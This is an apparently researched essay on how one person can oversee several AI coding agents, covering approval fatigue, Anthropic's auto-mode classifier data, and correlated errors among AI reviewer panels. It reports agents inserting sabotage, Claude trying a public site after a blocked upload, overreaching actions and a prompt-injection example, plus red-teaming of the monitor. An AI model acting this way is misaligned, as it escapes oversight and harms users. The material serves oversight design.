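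The developers typically started another agent because they were waiting for the first. One wanted to keep both themselves and the agents busy, which is efficient until several agents need an answer at the same time. The developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, and some agents sat waiting for answers to questions nobody had seen.

The researchers then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run side by side, records what each agent does, and shows on a dashboard which agent needs attention. They tested it on 16 other developers from the company. Each participant had 20 minutes for six coding tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six comparable tasks without it. The researchers varied the order.

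| Average per participant | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would feel comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |

The tool clearly helped people keep up, but it did not significantly improve their sense of control or how successful they felt at redirecting an agent. The sample was also small, and 15 of the 16 participants rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

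If 2.56 were a true fan-out, each agent would take up about 39% of a person's attention. With four agents, each would take up 25%. Both shares are far more than a robotaxi requires, probably in part because developers have to remember more. A remote assistant can judge whether a junction is clear without knowing anything about the journey, but a developer has to recall what an agent was doing and why. One interviewee "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot". Interaction time therefore includes the effort of recalling the agent's work.

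Feeling comfortable with four agents does not mean checking their work well. The trial did not require anyone to review or merge code, so it could not measure a catch rate. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. They also cite a six-week deployment of three research agents working at once, whose users struggled with the amount of information. On this evidence, three or four is a fair estimate of how many coding agents one person can keep busy, but the number whose work they can properly check may well be smaller.

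### Advice from a pool, approval from one person

Waymo's assistants worked as a pool, which shortens waits. If 70 people in the invented example shared one queue of 6,020 requests an hour, each would be exactly as busy as the lone person who faces 86, but the average time to an answer would fall from 15 minutes to under a minute, because a request waits only when all 70 are occupied. A lone custodian would need much more idle time to answer as promptly. Waymo's real pool is less flexible, since assistants may handle only the types of request they are certified to handle. Even a pool falls behind once requests exceed its total capacity, as apparently happened at Waymo.

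The assistants also had less authority than a custodian, because they gave advice that the cars could reject. This protects against some bad answers, but it didn't help cars that were still waiting for a response. The protection is also imperfect. Markey's office describes a case in which, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

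In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) describes a different rule for his company's driverless trucks. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Smith similarly argues that a car may not count as highly automated if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. An AI agent with a fail-closed rule also needs a safe place to stop. Pausing before moving a database does no harm, but pausing halfway through may leave customers locked out.

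A custodian working alone can also shorten the queue by spending less time reading each request. At 129 requests an hour, a custodian who cut the time spent on each from 40 seconds to under 28 could keep up, and most of the delay would disappear. Nothing suggests that Waymo's assistants did this, and the cars left standing at junctions are some evidence that they did not. Unlike a blocked junction, which brings complaints within minutes, hasty approvals can go unnoticed until one does damage.

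## Approving an agent's commands one by one: the Claude Code study

Researchers can rarely measure hasty approval in ordinary work, because most of what people approve is harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured it by experiment. Its coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer, and until August 2026 it normally asked for permission first. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would take over approval on most subscription plans, and published the data behind the decision.

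### What the testers caught

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage.

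The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue may explain only part of the drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the fastest clickers were also the ones who reached 50 prompts, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers who had answered few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so regular breaks alone would not have made them good reviewers.

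Many real users have stopped answering some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents harming users' files and lists problems with the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge.

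For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may just be tired. A custodian who clicks "don't ask again" at the end of a long day creates a permanent rule when they are likely to be too tired to judge it well.

### What a person adds to the classifier

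Under the automated check described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

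When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. At Anthropic, for example, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system prompts the user.

According to the published counts, the testers would have added little to this check, since they refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester approved. The testers refused 143 in all, so both must have caught 137. Neither caught the remaining 110.

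| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could stop a command, they would together have caught 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone caught 89.0%. Had their errors been independent, the combined catch rate would have been

1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) = 0.905

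or 90.5%. The shortfall is a case of correlated error. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, presumably because a command that looks innocent can fool both. Chance would seldom produce a gap that wide. However, Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used, and if there were only a few, one or two odd ones could account for much of it.

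Correlated errors were a minor problem, since the testers would have caught about ten more commands if their errors had been fully independent. They added little mainly because their catch rate was low. A custodian who independently caught 60% would have raised the combined rate to 95.6%.

Even with the classifier's 89% catch rate, a miss becomes more likely as dangerous commands accumulate. By the formula 1 − *c*^*k*, the chance of letting through at least one of ten is 69%. Adding a reviewer like these testers lowers the chance to 67%.

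### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests do not keep people safe, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an early independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported.

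The testers also had little to lose, because they did not own the code and no customer would suffer if they approved the wrong command. A founder whose business depends on a database would probably read a request to delete it more carefully. However, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them, though it is hard to say by how much.

Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show how catch rates vary between people. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or one in seven may have read every prompt while the others read none. In the second case, the average would be a poor guide to any particular custodian, and choosing the right person would matter a great deal.

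Anthropic built the classifier to stop destructive and irreversible actions, so the experiment's commands suited it. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The article gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, but in the earlier tests the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which is low enough to be practical.

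People catch far more unsafe requests when reviewing is their only task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary permission prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things. The rule-setters did worst, with about 60% of the overreaching actions going ahead. People who approved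 each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, which puts their catch rate near 60%. The automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more than the rules did, so in this study it did slightly worse than people rather than far better.

The rules failed largely because most of them left the decision until the agent was about to act. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had approved 133 when asked. To save attention by setting rules, a custodian has to choose "allow" or "never" for some of them.

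Unsafe requests were common in both experiments, which makes them easier to spot, and the participants had no coding to do. Anthropic's 13.6% therefore reflects how people answer prompts while trying to get something else done, as a solo founder usually does, rather than a fixed limit on human review.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, on the level of deleting rows from a live customer database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

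Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 1,000 of 20,000 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the manual sessions and 24 of the auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. That is 0.06% of all manual sessions but 0.12% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Serious harm may well be rarer in auto mode across all sessions, but the rates among flagged sessions are not enough to show it.

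### Reviewing plans instead of single commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Even a careful reviewer would approve most prompts, because most commands are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But the same users reject 39% of plans, the outlines that Claude presents for approval before it starts a task.

Users may reject a plan that isn't dangerous because they dislike the approach or have a better idea. Still, they have to read a plan to disagree with it, and evidently they do. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, while it is still easy to change course. The custodian is also the authority on whether the plan is what they wanted.

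A survey of 203 developers is consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

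Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were about as likely as other developers to approve its actions without close review. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to be reliable. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look than those who did not (70% against 43%). These figures are self-reported, but few people would exaggerate how often they skip a check.

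It therefore makes sense for a custodian to review what the agents are trying to do and the finished result, and to leave most single commands to an automated check. The classifier's errors support this division. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, and a good plan lets them clarify it.

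An agent may depart from its plan, though, and steps that each seem permissible can combine to cause harm. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The approval prompt looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

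The volunteers' unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with an ordinary prompt to 32.5% when they could also see the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log. They fell to 24.2% when the screen combined those facts into one statement of what the action would do. The last improvement could be chance, but the overall drop is large. However, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approvals of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. A lone custodian who takes twice as long over each request can handle only half as many, so a custodian given better prompts also needs to receive fewer of them.

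Wang, Li and Tian observe in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that, in most products, prompts to approve single commands are the ones people see most often and also the least informative.

### Where the single point of failure goes

Auto mode keeps a tired custodian from carelessly approving most of the dangerous commands, because the custodian no longer sees them. The classifier is then the only check on those commands before they run, so it replaces the custodian as their single point of failure.

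Auto mode's classifier is likely to repeat a mistake whenever the same situation comes up, for every user who depends on it, whereas a distracted person misses things haphazardly. The number of users who depend on it is growing, since auto mode later became the default for terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The classifier is also a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the agent it checks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that automated approvers, including auto mode running on another company's model, often miss harm hidden in a script when the command that runs it looks harmless.

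On the other hand, engineers can test a classifier thousands of times and repair it faster than anyone could improve a custodian's attention. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented examples and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier within two weeks, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

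When one agent delegates a task to another, the receiving agent treats the instruction as though the user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore examines the task when it is handed over, and reviews the receiving agent's actions before the result goes back. If it finds a problem in that review, it adds a warning but still passes on the result.

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% as long as such changes are rare and the reviewer treats them as a separate task. Someone who examines three a week can read each one properly. The difficulty is noticing that a change is high-stakes before an agent makes it. A custodian can avoid this problem by giving the agents no access to production, so that any such change requires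 a person, much as Grazier's server rejects any merge an agent attempts.

### When more review makes a system less safe

A cautious custodian might still prefer to see every request. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation in which this backfires. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to one person, whose reliability depends on how many requests they have already handled:

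r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and r(ℓ) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous request at that point. C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. The reviewer catches every dangerous request in the first C reviews. Each later review lowers r(ℓ) by two percentage points until it reaches its minimum of 20%.

If C = 25, the 50th review comes 25 reviews past the limit, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 and the reviewer misses half the dangerous requests. Reliability reaches its floor at the 65th review and stays there. Until then, each harmless request the guard sends past the limit makes the reviewer worse at catching later dangerous ones. Dangerous actions can therefore get through either because the guard sends too few requests for review or because it sends so many that a tired reviewer approves them.

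Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions and looked for the share of actions that the guard should send to the reviewer:

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation, not from observing people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and that assumption implies a best share below 100%. The percentages depend on a small set of deliberately difficult actions labelled by one person, and on a guard that judged them poorly. Three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, all played by a language model, agreed only moderately on which of the same 125 actions were risky.

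The assumed reviewer is also much better than Anthropic's testers. Even when most exhausted, it catches 20% of dangerous requests, more than the roughly 17% the testers caught when they were freshest. A realistic curve would start lower and rise again after a rest, which Turan's formula does not allow. With a stronger guard, the best share of requests to send to the reviewer would probably be smaller, because the reviewer would add less.

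In the model, the number of actions is also fixed. A custodian who can slow the agents down could instead review everything by having them do less. Grazier works this way, and his method is consistent with Turan's argument as long as he stops reading before he tires. A founder who wants both full review and full speed does not have this option. A custodian reaches the limit sooner with several agents, and Turan concludes that "one reviewer cannot be the oracle for many agents".

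### Whether overseeing agents wears away the skill

A night's sleep can restore attention but not lost skills. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Out-of-practice reviewers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests, or that an agent's plan is a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. The second shortcut limits how much protection reviewing plans can give.

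Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' approval. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing more of it, which would make careless approval even easier.

There is some measured evidence of an effect on skill. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents completed more of their tasks at first but understood the code less well. Reviewers need that understanding, but students are still acquiring it, so the result does not show how quickly an experienced developer would lose it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model's help. They call this evidence initial, and writing essays is further removed from reviewing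 code.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. This difference makes the task harder, but it does not show that people cannot learn it. Studies that follow the same reviewers over several years would be better evidence than either side has now.

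Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose suit someone working alone. Agents can finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, which replaces many small interruptions with a single review. They also recommend the regular unaided practice that Bainbridge advised, and planting errors for the reviewer to catch, with a break for anyone who misses one. Other remedies, such as dividing long tasks into shifts, need more people. They also want a reviewer who does not benefit from approval, a condition that a founder reviewing their own product can never meet.

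Anthropic's data on experienced users are more hopeful. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of the company's research, reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong instead of approving each action, which is a reasonable use of their experience.

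A simpler explanation for part of the change is that someone who approves each action can refuse it at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Anthropic also notes, in text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that manual approval was then the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting to suit themselves. The figures do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments or prevented any harm. Interrupting also depends on watching, and it is easier to follow one agent closely enough to know when to step in than to follow five.

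## One person advised by several AIs that agree

A custodian who cannot follow five agents closely may let them check one another's work and may then read only the verdicts. When every agent on a review panel like Grazier's approves a change, the custodian may be tempted to treat the decision as already made.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons why people go along with a group. They may take agreement among so many others as evidence that the group is right, or they may yield to social pressure because disagreeing alone is uncomfortable. Taking agreement as evidence can be rational, and someone who does so should reconsider on learning that all the reviewers are copies of one model. Learning this may have less effect on someone who feels outnumbered.

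In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines alongside actors who all gave the same wrong answer. According to Lee and Lee (2026), *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, participants followed the actors in about a third of these trials, although about a quarter of participants never did. Conformity peaked with three actors and weakened when even one person took the participant's side. Three recent experiments replaced the actors with AIs.

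### Panels of one, three and five

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested 348 people, 260 of them in the study of panel size. Each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave an answer, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and answered again.

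The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was right in 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the explanations that came with their predictions.

Participants were right 64% of the time on average before seeing any advice. In two of the three tasks, they did better with advice from three AIs than with advice from one. In the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. There was no reliable difference in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not reliably better than one in any task.

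The cases that matter most for a custodian are those in which the participant was right at first and most of the panel was wrong. With three AIs, participants kept their correct answer this often:

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two AIs wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

All of these people had recorded their own answer before they saw the advice. Writing down a judgement before looking at the agents' verdicts therefore gives a custodian only weak protection against a unanimous panel.

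Still, participants had some reason to follow the panel. When all three AIs were right about income, participants who had first answered wrongly switched to the correct answer 90% of the time, compared with 46% when only two AIs were right. When participants first disagreed with the panel's majority about income, they ended up right 57% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 51% if it was split. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for a custodian if wrongly approving one action can do far more harm than wrongly refusing another.

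Some participants conformed because they took the AIs' agreement as evidence, and others because they felt pressure. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", and another that they felt they "had to go along". In the reoffending task with five AIs, people who reported more pressure switched more often (a correlation of 0.42). But average pressure ratings were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, so most participants probably took the agreement as evidence.

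### Opinions, facts and pressure

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots presented the same arguments in the same order in every group, so only the number of speakers differed.

Three chatbots that disagreed with a participant shifted the participant's opinion 0.51 points towards their own on a six-point scale, while a single chatbot shifted it 0.16 points away. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large given that the extra chatbots added no new argument. Five chatbots produced no reliable shift compared with one, perhaps because some people resisted when they felt pushed.

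Pressure to agree was reported by 3% of participants with one chatbot, 12% of those with three and 20% of those with five. One participant compared the five chatbots to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". But participants did not rate the chatbots' information as more influential when there were more chatbots. Song and colleagues suggest that users see several agents with one opinion as a single system repeating itself.

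Participants also ended up with more extreme opinions when five chatbots agreed with them than when three did. Similarly, a custodian may become too sure of their own plan if every agent praises it.

In Lee and Lee's experiment, 127 people each held two discussions with three agents built on GPT-4o. One discussion was about a factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and the other was about a question of values, such as whether customers must always tip. All three agents argued against some participants throughout, while only one argued against others. In a third group, one agent opposed the participant at first, and the other two joined it in the third and fourth rounds. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the discussion and after each round.

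On factual claims, people's opinions moved furthest when all three agents disagreed with them. They moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations further than in the group whose agents changed sides, depending on the round. They also moved further than in the group with one opposing agent, by 0.67 standard deviations after the third round and 0.75 after the fourth. On questions of values, the differences between groups were close to zero.

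Many people moved back and forth rather than simply giving in, and some became surer of their original view. On factual claims, 46% of those facing three opponents changed sides at least once, compared with 26% of those facing one, but the sample was so small that a gap of this size could be due to chance.

Lee and Lee also wanted to separate compliance, going along in public, from conversion, a real change of belief. They asked participants whether pressure had made them answer against their true opinion, and whether their belief had changed. Neither measure differed between the groups. The experiment shows that unanimous agents influence people's answers, but not whether they do so through compliance or conversion. People may also be unaware that they gave in, or reluctant to admit it.

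These studies probably disagree in large part because they asked different kinds of questions. Questions about income or koalas have right answers, which a majority might know. Whether society should allow self-driving cars is partly a question of values, on which a majority has no special authority. Many of the questions a custodian faces are factual, such as whether a command will delete customer records, so the greater danger is probably that the custodian will mistake agreement for evidence.

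In Lee and Lee's experiment, the agents' agreement was no evidence that they were right, because all three ran on the same model and the researchers had told them which side to take.

### When agreement deserves trust

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three advisers, each right 70% of the time, judge it independently. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. They therefore agree in 37% of cases, and when they agree they are right

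0.343 / 0.370 = 92.7%

of the time. Now replace them with three copies of one adviser that always answer alike. The copies agree every time and are right 70% of the time, exactly as often as one of them alone. The custodian sees the same three ticks in both cases.

For *n* independent advisers who are each right with probability *p*, the chance that a unanimous verdict is right is

*p*^*n* / (*p*^*n* + (1 − *p*)^*n*)

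With five advisers at 70%, this comes to 98.6%. Five copies are still right only 70% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to approvals. If each of three reviewer agents wrongly approves 30% of dangerous actions, requiring all three to approve lets through 2.7% of those actions when the reviewers are independent, and 30% when they are copies. Reviewers that rarely disagree are either very accurate or not very independent. If three independent reviewers each also wrongly object to 30% of harmless actions, at least one will object to about 66% of them, and the custodian has to settle each dispute.

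### How far different models share their errors

Real language models fall somewhere between independent advisers and copies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. The 60% figure mentioned earlier comes from a leaderboard of 71 models, where chance would give 33%. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

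Newer measurements use the correlation between errors, written ρ (rho). It is 0 when one model's mistake makes another's no more likely, and 1 when both always fail on the same cases. The chance that two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first part is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

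Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two models with error rates of 8% would both be wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. That is about seven times as often, close to the 7.7 times the researchers measured.

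A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the three frontier models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Even a hundred models with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than two. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download) had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The measure describes how much independent information a panel holds, but does not predict how accurate the panel's vote will be.

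*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%.

A small extension of the earlier example gives a sense of what these correlations do. Suppose that in a fraction ρ of cases three advisers share a single judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between their errors is then exactly ρ. If each is still right 70% of the time, the results are:

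| Correlation of errors | Measured in | All three agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent advisers | 37% | 92.7% |
| 0.21 | Ten open-weight judges | 50% | 83% |
| 0.39 | Nine models from seven families | 62% | 78% |
| 0.56 | Three frontier models | 72% | 75% |
| 1 | Copies | 100% | 70% |

Frontier models are right more than 70% of the time. At 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.56, a unanimous verdict from three would be right about 95% of the time. The custodian can reasonably trust it more than a verdict from weaker models, but the first model's answer alone would justify most of that trust. Agreement from the other two raises the figure only from 92% to about 95%, while agreement from two independent advisers of the same accuracy would raise it to 99.9%.

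These measurements may overstate the problem somewhat. A test's official answer is occasionally wrong, and models that correctly reject it will appear to share an error. For Kohli's items, the official answer was the one most of 100 people chose. There is also some evidence that models complement each other. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that for each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, although on a set of open-ended mathematics problems all 17 models tested failed together 5.2% of the time. Even when one model is right, this helps a custodian only if they can tell which one.

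Many groups of agents run on one model, so they are closer to the case of the copies. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 answered each of a set of science questions 50 times. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers matched, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions.

Buying the second agent from another company helps less than one might hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to infer whether each model treated a claim as true. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. How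 often two models make the same error depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation, so lowering the correlation helps less than it seems to if those rates stay the same. A custodian choosing a reviewer should therefore give accuracy priority over difference from the first agent.

### Agents that conform to one another

The calculation so far assumes that the agents don't confer. If they discuss a question first, they can lose whatever independence they had. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports experiments in which agents that started in a correct majority kept the right answer over 97% of the time, but weaker agents facing a wrong majority tended to defer to it instead of weighing the evidence. Agents rarely overturned a wrong consensus, but the cases in which they did contributed most to final accuracy.

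Telling agents to care about being right does not stop them from abandoning correct answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a test in which the instructions promised a reward for each correct answer. Agents abandoned correct answers about as often as they did without that promise, and in many cases more often.

An agent that gives in to its peers may still hold the information that would have supported its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested four models on questions that require an intermediate fact, with scripted peers unanimously asserting a wrong answer. In every model, some of the agents that adopted the peers' answer still represented the original intermediate fact internally. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when that answer was hidden.

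A custodian may also appoint one agent to gather the others' views and report back. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that the representative agent became less accurate as more peers opposed it, and when those peers were more capable or made longer arguments. The custodian then reads a single confident summary and never learns that other agents disagreed.

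The simplest precaution is to collect each agent's verdict before it sees the others'. This may not reduce accuracy much. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites early work in which debate made models more factual, but also a later finding by Choi and colleagues that debating agents did no better than agents answering separately when the researchers combined both groups' answers in the same way.

People are poor at discounting agreement that has spread through a group. In Lee and Lee's factual task, participants who saw the agents switch to the minority view one by one ended up 0.77 standard deviations more confident than those who faced a single steady opponent. One participant took the growing support for the minority as a sign of having "missed something". In a real group of agents, those that switch later may add no new information.

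### Showing dissent, and its limits

This suggests that an interface should show the custodian which agents disagreed and why, instead of a line of ticks. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views, and their results with three AIs support this. But their questions had only two answers, so when the majority disagreed with the participant, a lone dissenter had to agree with the participant. The benefit may come from having an ally, as it did for Asch's participants. A custodian who suspects a problem that no agent has mentioned would not get this help.

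A dissenting AI also protected participants less reliably in larger panels. When all five AIs gave the same wrong answer about income, participants kept their correct answer 20% of the time, compared with 51% when one AI dissented. On reoffending, the share fell from 58% to 50% with a dissenter. Neither difference was statistically reliable, but a single dissenter did make participants less likely to follow the majority on reoffending and dating, whether the majority was right or wrong.

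When the advisers split three to two, their advice no longer improved accuracy in any of the three tasks, and participants' confidence fell in two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. The advice may also have failed to help because participants had five explanations to read but gained no more information than one adviser would give. If five advisers are independent and each is right 70% of the time, opposing votes cancel out, so a three-to-two majority is also right 70% of the time. A four-to-one majority is right 92.7% of the time, the same as three advisers who agree.

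When the AIs split almost evenly, it is sensible for a custodian to hold the action while looking for outside evidence, such as a test result or a backup. This is easier with a short queue, because every displayed disagreement takes time to read. Someone facing a hundred requests a day has time to do this only for actions that are hard to undo.

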